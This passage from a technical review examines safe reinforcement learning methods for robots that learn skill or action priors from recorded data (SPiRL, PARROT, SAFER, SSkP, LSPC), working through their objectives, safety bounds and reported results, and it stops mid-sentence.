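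Suppose the two-route delivery robot learns its prior from logs in which 2% of trips used the short route. For a single choice like this, the best policy multiplies each option's prior probability by e^(reward/α) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The short route earns 4 more than the long one, so the odds of taking it are

(0.02 / 0.98) × e^(4/α)

With α = 4, the robot takes the short route on about 5% of trips. With α = 1, it does so on 53%, about twice the 25% that the cost limit allows. Choosing δ instead of α does not help much, because the designer still does not know what cost a given δ implies. Pertsch and colleagues used δ = 1 for a maze and δ = 5 for two robot-arm tasks. For the delivery robot, a divergence of 1 would allow the short route on 43% of trips, and a divergence of 5 would allow it on every trip. The values for their tasks and for the delivery robot are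 not directly comparable, because a ten-number skill is a much richer choice than a route.

The prior made learning much faster. In a maze four times as large as those in the recordings, where the agent received reward only near the goal, SPiRL was the only method that reached the goal. In a block-stacking task, it stacked an average of 3.5 blocks, compared with 1.5 for the best baseline. The skills were not enough without the prior. An agent that sampled skills at random in the maze often hit walls, while one that sampled them from the prior went through doorways and along corridors. The paper suggests that a prior learned from human demonstrations could also steer exploration away from skills that endanger the robot or others.

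In one test relevant to that suggestion, Pertsch and colleagues trained a prior on recordings from a mediocre maze policy, which hit walls an average of 2.5 times per trajectory. The original recordings contained no collisions. With the worse prior, the agent explored less widely but still learned to reach a distant goal every time, in under a million steps. The team measured success but not collisions, so the test shows that SPiRL can learn a task from data containing collisions, but not whether the agent learns to collide as well. There is reason to expect that it would, because the prior is trained to reproduce every recorded sequence.

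### PARROT: every action stays within reach

Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, built a prior over single actions. Their method, PARROT, uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data and can also run in reverse. At each step the flow takes a noise vector z and a camera image s and outputs an action a = f(z; s). Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions, which is

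log p(a|s) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂a)|, where z = f⁻¹(a; s)

The noise comes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so the first term is highest when z is zero. The second term accounts for how much the flow stretches the noise. Where the flow spreads a small range of noise values over a wide range of actions, each of those actions gets a low density.

For a robot that only has to choose a steering angle, the flow could be as simple as a = 10 + 2z when there is a shelf on the left. Random values of z then produce angles between 6 and 14 degrees to the right about 95% of the time. In an open hall, the same network might produce a = 30z, which allows almost any direction. The high-level policy chooses z at random at first, then learns from reward which values work best.

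Because the flow is invertible, every action has a z that produces it. Driving straight on beside the shelf requires z = −5. Random noise falls that low about once in 3.5 million draws, but the policy can choose −5 every time if that earns more reward. Singh and colleagues count this control as an advantage because it lets the agent improve on the recorded behaviour. It is also a safety weakness, because reinforcement learning can make dangerous actions common even though the flow makes them rare at the start of training.

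The team generated recordings with scripted policies in simulation and kept the 50,000 trajectories that ended in a successful grasp or rearrangement. PARROT learned most new tasks, which involved objects that were not in the recordings, much faster than the other methods. An agent that learned without recordings made no progress on any task. However, a prior trained only on grasping failed almost completely at picking objects up and placing them elsewhere, because the gripper never opened in the recordings. A safe action that is missing from the data, such as an emergency stop, could be just as hard for an agent to discover.

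Singh and colleagues left safe exploration to future work. A direct successor, *APC-RL* (2026), handles demonstrations that do not match the new task with a high-level selector that combines several flows.

### Why safe examples may not be enough

Slack and colleagues argue that training PARROT only on safe recordings can fail to make it safe. Unsafe actions are then out of distribution, and a flow can give such data a high likelihood. The training objective scores the flow only on the recorded actions, so it doesn't directly measure how likely a collision has become.

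The best-known evidence comes from images. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained a flow on pictures of clothing and found that it assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They explain that flows learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in many kinds of picture, and learn less about what the picture shows. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still describes such errors as frequent.

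Robot actions are much simpler than images, so this evidence may not carry over. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared 14 ways to detect abnormal entries in 47 tabular datasets and found that the likelihood from a flow worked best on average. They attribute the difference from images to weaker links between features and to the smaller number of features, usually under 100 compared with 3,072 for a small colour image. An action for SAFER's robot arm is only a handful of numbers, so it is closer in size to a table row than to an image. But the flow also takes a camera image as input, and an unfamiliar image could make its likelihood unreliable even for a simple action.

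*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a broader objection that applies even to simple data. Suppose normal measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal ones follow a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. When one measurement of each kind is compared, an exact model of the normal data gives the normal one the higher likelihood about 86% of the time. A wrong model centred far below 0 does so about 92% of the time, because it always gives the smaller number the higher likelihood. A closer fit to safe actions therefore may not make a flow better at excluding unsafe ones.

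The most relevant evidence comes from Slack and colleagues, who tested both methods on recordings from a grasping task that they had not used in training. PARROT gave high likelihoods to unsafe actions, while SAFER gave them much lower ones. PARROT's violations also spiked at the start of later training, when the agent relies most on the prior. These results show that the problem occurs in at least one set of robot tasks, but not how common it is elsewhere.

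### Raising one likelihood and lowering another

SAFER requires a label for every recorded state and action, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Its stated goal is to maximise reward while keeping the probability of a violation below a threshold in every state.

SAFER adds a safety variable c, a list of eight numbers, to the inputs of PARROT's flow, so that a = f(z; s, c). A neural network infers c from the last 16 camera images. Earlier images may show something the current one doesn't, such as the position of an obstacle that the arm now hides. The network outputs a probability distribution over c, and the robot uses its mean when it acts.

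Training on safe actions alone would not force c to carry information about safety. Slack and colleagues therefore add a chance constraint, which limits how often a quantity may be too large:

P_c( p(a_unsafe | s, c) > ε ) ≤ ξ

For most values of c that the network might infer, the flow must give a recorded unsafe action a density of at most ε. This probability over values of c differs from the probability that the robot acts unsafely, which also depends on what the high-level policy chooses.

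This constraint is hard to optimise directly, so the team uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability on the left by the average density divided by ε. If the average density is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, for example, the density can exceed ε for at most 10% of the values of c. The team subtracts a multiple of this bound from the training objective and then replaces the density with its logarithm. The result is

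maximise E_c[ log p(a_safe | s, c) − w log p(a_unsafe | s, c) ] − KL(q(c | images) ‖ p(c))

The first term makes recorded safe actions more likely, and the second makes recorded unsafe actions less likely. The third term keeps the inferred distribution of c close to a fixed distribution, which limits how much c can depend on the images. The weight w stays fixed during training.

Because the penalty uses the logarithm of the density, training can keep improving the objective by pushing unsafe actions further away, even if this distorts the rest of the flow. Before weighting, cutting the density of an unsafe action from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves the objective by 4.6, and every further hundredfold cut adds another 4.6. With a penalty on the density itself, the same cut would gain only 0.0099, and further cuts would gain almost nothing because a density cannot fall below zero. Slack and colleagues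 chose the logarithm for numerical stability, but they report that the unbounded term can itself make training unstable. The replacement also breaks their derivation of the final objective as a lower bound on the constrained one, because −log p is always greater than −p.

The researchers limit the size of each update and freeze the second term if it starts to diverge. They also tried only very small weights, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Some runs with a popular optimiser still diverged, so they switched to another.

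Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, put a ceiling on the repulsion instead. CARF trains a robot policy on successful and failed demonstrations. A separate network first divides the failed ones into useful parts, decisive mistakes and ambiguous parts, and the program discards the ambiguous parts. The penalty for the mistakes is

max(0, L_useful − L_mistake)

where L is the policy's average error in reproducing the recorded actions. If the error is 0.20 on the useful parts and 0.15 on the mistakes, the penalty is 0.05, and training pushes the policy away from the mistakes. Once their error reaches 0.20, the penalty is zero and the push stops. Zhao and colleagues report consistent improvements over methods that imitate only successes or imitate everything, in simulation and on real robots. Their failures are failures to complete a task, such as hanging up a mug, so the results support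 the training technique but don't measure safety.

### A bound on the latent actions

SAFER's flow is invertible, like PARROT's, so the high-level policy can still choose an unsafe action even when the flow makes it unlikely. SAFER therefore restricts each component of z to an interval (−η, η). To set η, it runs the flow in reverse on the recorded safe and unsafe actions to find the z that produces each one. It then starts with a wide interval and shrinks it until unsafe actions make up no more than a chosen share, such as 15%, of the recorded actions inside.

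The share of unsafe actions in an interval depends on the mix of recordings. Suppose an interval contains 900 safe actions and 100 unsafe ones, so 10% are unsafe. If the designer had collected three times as many unsafe examples of the same kind, 25% would be unsafe. Neither figure is the chance that a trained agent acts unsafely, because the high-level policy learns from reward alone, with no penalty for violations, and could come to favour the unsafe part of the interval.

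Slack and colleagues nevertheless argue that a suitable interval guarantees safety for any policy. In Proposition 4.2, they claim that some η exists for which every z in (−η, η) produces a safe action, in all states and for all values of c. Their proof sketch assumes that every state has at least one safe action and that the trained prior is optimal, meaning that every safe action is much more likely than every unsafe one. They then reason that likely actions have a z close to zero, so the unsafe actions must lie further out.

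The second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The team chose a bound that admits 15% unsafe actions, which suggests that the trained flow did not satisfy this assumption. The argument also omits the likelihood formula's term for stretching. An unlikely action can still have a z of zero if the flow stretches the space around it enough.

For example, suppose a gripper moves sideways by an amount a between −1 and 1. Moves between −0.2 and 0.2 hit a thin wall, and all others are safe. The flow gives the unsafe moves a total probability of 1%, spread evenly, and spreads the other 99% evenly over the safe moves. Each safe move then has about 25 times the density of each unsafe one. But an invertible flow with only one dimension has to keep the values in order, or exactly reverse them, so the middle of the noise produces the middle of the range of moves. At z = 0, the gripper hits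 the wall. Every interval around zero therefore contains unsafe moves, and narrowing it makes random draws more dangerous:

| η | Unsafe share of random draws |
|---|---|
| no bound | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

Giving the wall a smaller but nonzero probability would not help. With more dimensions, a flow can arrange the actions to avoid this problem, but the proof does not show that it will.

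Even where a safe interval exists, the proposition does not specify its width. The same η must work in every state, so the most dangerous state determines the width for all of them. If η is very small, the agent can do almost nothing except the action that z = 0 produces in each state, and that action may never complete the task. When the team varied the bound on one test task, the tightest settings lowered both violations and success, and a bound near 15% gave the best balance. The team also compared the bounds with the observed share of unsafe actions and judged them well calibrated. That test drew actions at random from the prior, so it does not cover an agent that has learned which actions earn the most reward.

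### Six tasks from the game Operation

The experiments used a simulated robot arm in tasks modelled on the game Operation. The arm had to lift an object out of a box, and touching the box was a violation. The team built 40 tasks with different objects and boxes. For each task, a scripted policy with added noise produced 1,000,000 steps of recordings, which the team labelled for violations and eventual success. The team then evaluated the methods on six of the harder tasks. The description of the setup does not make clear whether the prior had already trained on recordings from those six, so the results may not measure transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

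Each agent trained online for 50,000 steps per task, and SAFER used the 15% bound. PARROT's prior was trained only on recordings that were safe and successful. Contextual PARROT added the safety variable but not the term that makes unsafe actions less likely. The last baseline was SAC without recordings. The table gives the average success rate, then the average number of violations during training.

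| Task | SAFER | PARROT | Contextual PARROT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0%, 610 | 0.0%, 6,332 | 5.0%, 5,929 | 0.0%, 2,045 |
| 2 | 87.4%, 51 | 12.8%, 307 | 24.2%, 1,576 | 0.0%, 876 |
| 3 | 89.3%, 10 | 25.7%, 13 | 27.0%, 1,039 | 0.0%, 1,055 |
| 4 | 28.1%, 455 | 16.1%, 541 | 0.7%, 5,056 | 0.0%, 2,736 |
| 5 | 54.4%, 1,707 | 33.9%, 2,414 | 7.3%, 2,796 | 0.0%, 2,188 |
| 6 | 83.3%, 7 | 6.3%, 932 | 12.0%, 2,085 | 2.3%, 756 |

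SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. Its reduction in violations was largest on Task 6, where it had 7 (standard deviation 9) and PARROT had 932 (standard deviation 844). On Tasks 3 and 4, SAFER's advantage was in success rate, because the two methods' violation counts overlapped almost completely. On Task 4, for example, SAFER had 455 violations (standard deviation 470) and PARROT had 541 (standard deviation 461).

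The uncertainty in the success rates is harder to judge. The paper reports the rates as percentages, with standard deviations of 0.3 or less. Runs whose violation counts differ so much are unlikely to have such similar success rates, so the deviations are probably fractions, and 0.2 would mean 20 percentage points.

The 15% bound does not explain the low violation counts. Over 50,000 steps, it allows 7,500 violations, and every method averaged fewer than that on every task, even the methods without a bound. SAC almost never succeeded, but it had fewer violations than PARROT on Tasks 1, 5 and 6, probably because its arm rarely reached into the box and so had few chances to touch it.

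Another baseline, Prior-Explore, raises doubts about how much of the safety comes from the prior. It took 90% of its actions from SAFER's flow and the rest from an ordinary SAC policy. It had between 2,240 and 6,203 violations per task, more than SAC alone on all six, and succeeded at most 3% of the time. On Task 1, even if each of the roughly 5,000 SAC actions had coincided with a violation, about 1,200 violations would still have occurred on actions drawn from the flow. The paper does not specify whether the bound applied to this baseline. Either way, random draws from the flow did not keep the robot safe, so the low counts in the table must depend heavily on what the high-level policy learned, possibly because a policy that soon learns to lift the object out cleanly makes fewer clumsy attempts.

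### Which parts of the method matter

When the team removed the safety variable but kept the rest of the training objective, success never exceeded 10% on Tasks 2 and 5. The paper's text says the full method succeeds at least 60% of the time on both tasks, but its table gives 54.4% for Task 5. Both figures are far above 10%, so the error does not change the conclusion.

SAFER made the agent safer only by combining the safety variable with unsafe examples, which it used as actions to avoid. Contextual PARROT, which had the variable but learned only from safe and successful recordings, had more violations than plain PARROT on five of the six tasks. Adding unsafe actions from successful trajectories to PARROT's training data increased violations and reduced success, as one would expect from a method that imitates everything in its data.

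The experiments include no constraint-based method, because the team assumed that safety labels would be available only in the offline data.

Slack and colleagues say the main limitation is the labelled data. Too few recordings or poor labels could harm the skills, and without unsafe examples the method may not learn constraints that carry over to new situations. They advise against running an unsafe policy on a real machine to collect such examples and recommend using past failures or a simulator. A simulator can also detect every contact with the box, whereas on a real robot a person or a sensor would have to supply the labels. Recovery RL also needs recorded violations, but its critic keeps learning from new ones during online training. SAFER's flow is fixed by then, so its prior can't learn about dangers that weren't in the recordings.

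### Later work on learning from failures

No one seems to have independently replicated SAFER, but several later methods address its weak points. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) reduces the need for labels. It needs only a set of undesirable trajectories, and it learns from them a cost that estimates how likely behaviour is to be undesirable.

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids the unstable repulsion term. Recorded collisions lower the estimated value of the actions that led to them, but the policy never trains on those actions directly. The paper argues that this keeps undesirable behaviour out of the policy while using the information in the failures.

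Other work changes which actions the agent can reach. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a flow to produce only feasible actions, which requires a designer to specify what is feasible in each state. *SPAARS* (2026) first explores in a latent space learned from safe demonstrations, where online training cannot push the robot's joints beyond the highest torques in the recordings. According to the paper, this ensures a minimum level of safety but limits exploration. SPAARS then gradually opens up the full range of actions, which lets the agent outperform the demonstrations but removes the protection of the latent space.

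Two methods combine skills with an explicit measure of harm, which SAFER's online stage lacks. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) places a skill-choosing policy inside a CMDP, and *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) predicts how risky a skill is before the agent uses it.

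## Safe Skill Planning: predicting the risk of a skill before using it

SAFER's prior stops learning once online training begins, and its high-level policy learns from reward alone. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, by Hanping Zhang and Yuhong Guo of Carleton University, introduces Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), which uses a measure of risk throughout online training. SSkP uses SPiRL's skill model, with ten numbers representing each skill and H = 10 actions per sequence. It adds a skill risk predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability f(s, z) that using skill z in state s leads to a violation. Before each decision, the agent searches for a skill with a low predicted risk.

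### Unlabelled examples instead of safe ones

To train the predictor, a program goes through the demonstrations state by state. If a violation occurs within the next ten steps, it stores the state and a skill as a positive (unsafe) example. Otherwise, it stores the pair as unlabelled. For example, if a robot falls 57 steps into an episode, the last ten states before the fall give positive examples and the other 47 give unlabelled ones.

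Zhang and Guo leave the other pairs unlabelled, rather than calling them safe, because a careful demonstrator rarely has accidents, so positive examples are scarce, and because a decision that caused no accident may still have come close to one. For example, a robot that stumbled and caught itself might fall the next time. Researchers call learning from such data positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

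In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) had already applied a similar idea to single actions. Their classifier compared actions from trajectories that ended in a violation with actions from all trajectories, so it needed no examples of safe actions either.

For each SSkP example, the program draws a random skill from the skill prior, based only on the state. It does this for every state because fewer than ten actions remain near the end of a trajectory, too few to encode as a skill. The label, however, records what the demonstrator's actions led to, not what the drawn skill would have done. Pretraining can therefore teach the predictor which states are dangerous, but direct evidence about which skills are safer in a given state has to come from online training.

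### A loss that needs no safe examples

Suppose for a moment that every pair had a correct label, and let κ be the class prior, the share of all pairs that are unsafe. The usual loss for a classifier would be

κ E_unsafe[−log f] + (1 − κ) E_safe[−log(1 − f)]

The first term grows when the predictor gives unsafe pairs a low risk, and the second grows when it gives safe pairs a high one. Without safe examples, the program cannot calculate the second term directly. But the full set of pairs is a mixture of unsafe and safe ones, so

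E_all[−log(1 − f)] = κ E_unsafe[−log(1 − f)] + (1 − κ) E_safe[−log(1 − f)]

and the missing term is

(1 − κ) E_safe[−log(1 − f)] = E_all[−log(1 − f)] − κ E_unsafe[−log(1 − f)]

SSkP uses the unlabelled pairs for the first average on the right and the positive pairs for the second. For example, suppose κ is 10% and the predictor gives a risk of 0.8 to every unsafe pair and 0.1 to every safe one. The average of −log(1 − f) is 1.61 for unsafe pairs and 0.105 for safe ones, so the average over all pairs is 0.256. Subtracting 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.161 leaves 0.095, the safe pairs' contribution to the overall average.

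With few positive examples, a flexible network can exploit the subtraction. If it memorises them and gives each a risk of 0.999, the subtracted amount rises to about 0.69. The estimated loss on safe pairs can then fall well below zero, which is impossible for the true loss. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, saw this happen when they trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 positive examples and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The training loss became negative while the error on new digits grew. They stopped it by replacing any negative estimate with zero, and SSkP uses the same correction:

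κ E_positive[−log f] + max(0, E_unlabelled[−log(1 − f)] − κ E_positive[−log(1 − f)])

### What the class prior assumes

The designer has to supply κ or estimate it. Bekker and Davis point out that the data alone cannot determine it. If 5% of pairs are labeled unsafe, κ could be 5%, with every unsafe pair labeled, or 10%, with half of them unlabeled. Telling these cases apart requires an assumption, such as that some kinds of pairs are always unsafe. Zhang and Guo cite methods for estimating κ but do not report the value they used.

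The loss also assumes that the unlabelled pairs are a separate random sample of all pairs. SSkP instead splits one set of recordings, so the unlabelled set lacks the pairs labelled unsafe. In the example, if half of the unsafe pairs have labels, the unsafe share of the remaining pairs drops from 10% to 5.3%. The calculation becomes 0.185 − 0.161 = 0.024, a quarter of the correct value, and the loss favours overestimates of risk. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that this mismatch significantly worsens methods designed for separate samples, and derived new weights to correct it. The SSkP paper does not mention such a correction.

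These errors may do little harm, because SSkP's search uses only the order of the predicted risks. Bekker and Davis explain that if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, even a classifier that treats unlabelled examples as negative will rank examples correctly in the ideal case. The ranking is also preserved if less obvious positives are less likely to have labels, which fairly describes near misses. An ordinary classifier might therefore have worked as well. Zhang and Guo did not try one, so their experiments do not show whether PU learning helped.

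### Searching for the least risky skill

At each decision, the planner starts from the policy's current distribution over skills. It samples 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and forms a new normal distribution with their mean and variance. It does this six times, then draws one skill from the final distribution for the robot to carry out. This is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for minimizing or maximizing a function when its slope is hard to use.

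Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a shelf and its skill is a single number, with higher values taking it further from the shelf. The policy's distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the planner samples eight skills and keeps three.

| Skill | Predicted risk | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 60% | no |
| −0.8 | 45% | no |
| −0.3 | 30% | no |
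| 0.1 | 22% | no |
| 0.5 | 12% | yes |
| 0.9 | 6% | yes |
| 1.3 | 8% | yes |
| 1.8 | 15% | no |

The new mean is (0.5 + 0.9 + 1.3)/3 = 0.9. The new variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3 ≈ 0.107, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.33. In the next round, about 95% of the samples will fall between 0.3 and 1.5. The average predicted risk was 25% for all eight skills and 9% for the three the planner kept.

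Reward affects this search only through the starting distribution, and six rounds can move far from it. If the predicted risk falls steadily in one direction, keeping the best eighth in each round shifts the mean by almost three of the policy's original standard deviations in total. The planner has no risk threshold, so it will go just as far to reduce a risk from 0.2% to 0.1% as from 40% to 20%. This can reduce reward for very little gain in safety, and can lead the robot to out-of-distribution skills, where the predictor may underestimate the risk.

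*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the cross-entropy method more sparingly. The robot follows its original plan unless the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, in which case the planner looks for the closest plan that stays within it. In simulated navigation and arm-control tasks, this raised the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation by 13 to 42 percentage points. The closest safe plan can be to stop moving, so the team added a penalty for losing speed. SSkP's planner has no such penalty, though standing still may well be the least risky skill.

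SSkP also plans only one skill ahead, because its predictor estimates the chance of a violation but not where the robot will end up. *Skill-Based Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier approach, trains a model to predict the outcome of each skill, so it can plan further ahead.

### Ten actions at a time

Once the planner has chosen a skill, the robot carries out all ten actions unless a violation ends the episode. As with SPiRL, it cannot react to anything that happens during those actions. However, planning a whole skill at once takes less computation. Each decision takes 6 × 512 = 3,072 risk predictions, or about 307 per step, and a planner that chose every action separately would need ten times as many.

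The ten-step horizon can also make the warning come too late. Suppose a skill makes the robot lose its balance at once, and the robot hits the ground 15 steps later. The last ten states before the impact are positive examples, but the state where the robot chose the bad skill is not. The predictor may then predict a high risk only when no skill can prevent the fall.

During online training, the program stores each skill the robot used, paired with the state where that skill began. It also stores the states the robot passed through during the skill, each paired with a new skill sampled from the skill prior. If the skill the robot used ended in a violation, all of these pairs become positive examples. Otherwise, they all become unlabelled examples. Only the first pair in each group contains a skill the robot used, so only about one pair in ten shows how the choice of skill affected the outcome.

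After every episode, the program updates the predictor on the enlarged collection and then updates the policy. The policy learns from the reward and from SPiRL's penalty for departing from the skill prior. There is no separate penalty for violations, although a robot that falls misses any reward it could have received in the rest of the episode.

### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. A violation occurs when a robot falls over or, for Cheetah, when its head touches the ground. The first violation ends the episode. Each method trained online for one million steps, with five runs per robot.

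The baselines included Recovery RL, CPQ, which learns a cautious policy from offline data, and SMBPO. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) introduced SMBPO and these versions of the four tasks. SMBPO learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates the next ten steps and heavily penalises the policy for simulated violations.

The main score divides reward by violations:

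score = 1,000 × (total reward / number of steps) / number of violations

| Robot | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

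SSkP's average was 18% higher than the next best method's in Cheetah and 25% higher in Hopper. It was nearly equal to Recovery RL's in Humanoid and lower than SMBPO's in Ant. The runs varied so much that even the larger leads are uncertain. In Cheetah, SSkP led SMBPO by 27 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 21 if the deviations in the table are standard deviations between runs.

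The number of runs is unclear. A 2025 preprint of *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* reports the same 16 averages, to the last digit, but attributes them to three runs. Two extra runs would almost certainly have changed some of the averages.

### What the ratio hides

Like Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations, this score can favour an agent that does very little. This seems to have happened in Ant, where SMBPO had the best score although its reward curve showed it had not learned a good policy. The table may therefore understate how well SSkP did in Ant. CPQ likewise scored better than SMBPO in Hopper, despite ending with very low rewards on all four robots.

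The score also depends on the length of training. If an agent kept earning reward and falling at the same rate, doubling the number of steps would halve its score. Because the score covers all of training, it does not show how often the finished policy falls or whether any method would meet a given cost limit.

SSkP's safety advantage looks smaller when reward and violations are plotted separately. In Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, it had about as many violations as the second-best method, excluding CPQ, which had the fewest. Its advantage in Hopper and Humanoid was mainly higher reward. In Cheetah, its reward was also similar to that of Recovery RL and SMBPO.

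These figures exclude the accidents that occurred in producing the demonstrations. Zhang and Guo recorded 100,000 steps from an SMBPO agent that had trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as the online training in the comparison. SSkP learned its skills from these recordings, while the SMBPO baseline had one million steps of training and no demonstrations. A designer who already had the longer-trained agent might use it instead of SSkP. The experiments do not test whether SSkP's skills or risk estimates transfer to a new task.

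The data may also have been a poor fit for Recovery RL, because that method was designed to learn from accidents caused on purpose, and a well-trained agent whose episodes end at the first fall has far fewer accidents.

The comparison doesn't include CPO or any Lagrangian baseline. Thomas and colleagues had earlier compared SMBPO with several Lagrangian methods on the same four robots and found that SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards with far fewer violations. This is only indirect evidence about SSkP, since the two sets of experiments used different data and settings.

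### Removing parts of the method

In Ant and Hopper, Zhang and Guo compared the full method with two simpler versions. The version with no risk predictor, which took its skills straight from the policy, did worst. The version that sampled 512 skills once and used the one with the lowest predicted risk did better, but the full method earned substantially more reward with fewer violations. The full method also examined six times as many skills, so part of its advantage could come from the extra samples rather than from refitting the distribution.

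Zhang and Guo also tracked the predicted risk over the six rounds. It fell for all four robots, and levelled off within four rounds for Ant and Cheetah. They conclude that planning makes the skills safer, but the planner minimises this same prediction, so the predicted risk would fall even if the predictor were wrong. The comparison with the simpler versions is better evidence because it uses actual violations in the simulator.

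The last experiment reduced the amount of offline data.

| Share of the demonstrations | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.54 | 8.86 |
| 50% | 19.30 | 7.96 |
| 20% | 15.09 | 6.17 |
| 10% | 10.06 | 4.94 |

With a tenth of the demonstrations, or 10,000 steps, SSkP scored lower on both robots than any of the other methods had in the main comparison. In Hopper, it needed between a tenth and a fifth of the demonstrations to match SMBPO, which used none. The skill model and the risk predictor both learn from the demonstrations, so the drop could come from worse skills, worse risk estimates or both.

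## Learning a safe policy from fixed data alone

SAFER and SSkP learn from recordings and then continue training in the environment, where the agent still has accidents. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns its entire policy from recordings that list the reward and cost of every step. It does not act in the environment until deployment, so it cannot test its estimates of danger there during training.

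*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC). LSPC first trains a model to generate the kinds of action that led to low costs in the recordings, then searches among the actions this model can generate for those that earn high reward.

### Estimating values from recorded actions only

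Both stages need estimates of the reward and cost that follow an action. Ordinary Q-learning looks one step ahead and assumes that the agent will then take the action with the best estimate. Offline, that action may not appear in the data at all, so its estimate is an untested guess. LSPC uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which only ever evaluates recorded actions. One network, Q(s, a), learns to predict r + γV(s′). Another, V(s), learns to minimise

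|ξ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise. Koirala and colleagues set ξ to 0.7, so errors are weighted by 0.7 when V is too low and by 0.3 when it is too high. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common actions in some state, worth 0 and 10. Their average is 5, but V settles at 7, closer to the value of the better action.

For costs, LSPC reverses the sign of u. If the two actions cost 0 and 10, V settles at 3. As written, the formula encourages underestimates of cost, because it is calculated as if the agent will later choose better actions than the average recorded one. Koirala and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a conservative choice that discourages underestimates. The method does add some caution by training two cost networks and using the higher estimate.

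### Safe behaviour as a region of codes

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) consists of an encoder, which turns a state and an action into a code z of 32 numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that random codes produce plausible actions. An ordinary CVAE would imitate everything in the data. LSPC gives each recorded action a weight w and minimises

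E[ w(s, a) · ( −log p(a|s, z) + KL(q(z|s, a) ‖ N(0, 1)) ) ], where w(s, a) = e^(λ(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a)))

Here p is the decoder, q is the encoder, and V_c and Q_c are the cost estimates. With λ = 2, the value used in the experiments, an action with an estimated cost of 0 gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one with an estimated cost of 2.

Suppose the delivery robot's logs contain equal numbers of close passes by a shelf, with an estimated cost of 2, and wide passes, with a cost of 0. The decoder then trains as if 98% of the passes had been wide. If the logs held 100 close passes for every wide one, close passes would still make up 65% of the weighted data. Because the weights change the proportions of the data without removing the dangerous actions, a single safe sample cannot be enough to learn the best policy, however long the training lasts. Koirala and colleagues suggest that it would be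 enough in the ideal case. In the driving tasks, they removed some dangerous actions by giving zero weight to steps whose estimated cost was above 0.02.

The decoder supports two policies. LSPC-S draws random codes from a narrow region around zero. LSPC-O adds a network that chooses a code for each state, with every number kept between −ε and ε. This network learns to minimise

−E[ e^(ζ(Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s))) · log p(a|s, z) ]

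where Q_r and V_r are the reward estimates and ζ plays the same role as λ. In other words, it looks for codes that make the decoder reproduce the most rewarding recorded actions. Costs do not appear in this objective, so the only protection comes from the decoder, which stays fixed during this step, and from ε.

SAFER bounds latent actions in a similar way, which raises the same question of whether actions near the centre are safe. Koirala and colleagues call the centre a high-probability region. The density is highest there, but a random code of 32 numbers has all of them within ±0.25 less than once in 10²² draws. The decoder therefore gets little direct training in the region where LSPC uses it, although this may not matter if most of the 32 numbers don't affect the action. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that LSPC-O can exploit the decoder's errors to gain reward, and that they have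 no theory for choosing ε. They set it to 0.25 in most tasks and to 0.6 in all but one of the tasks in one simulator, where costs were low enough to leave room for more reward.

### A bound that depends on the unknown best policy

Koirala and colleagues prove that the final policy exceeds the cost limit by at most

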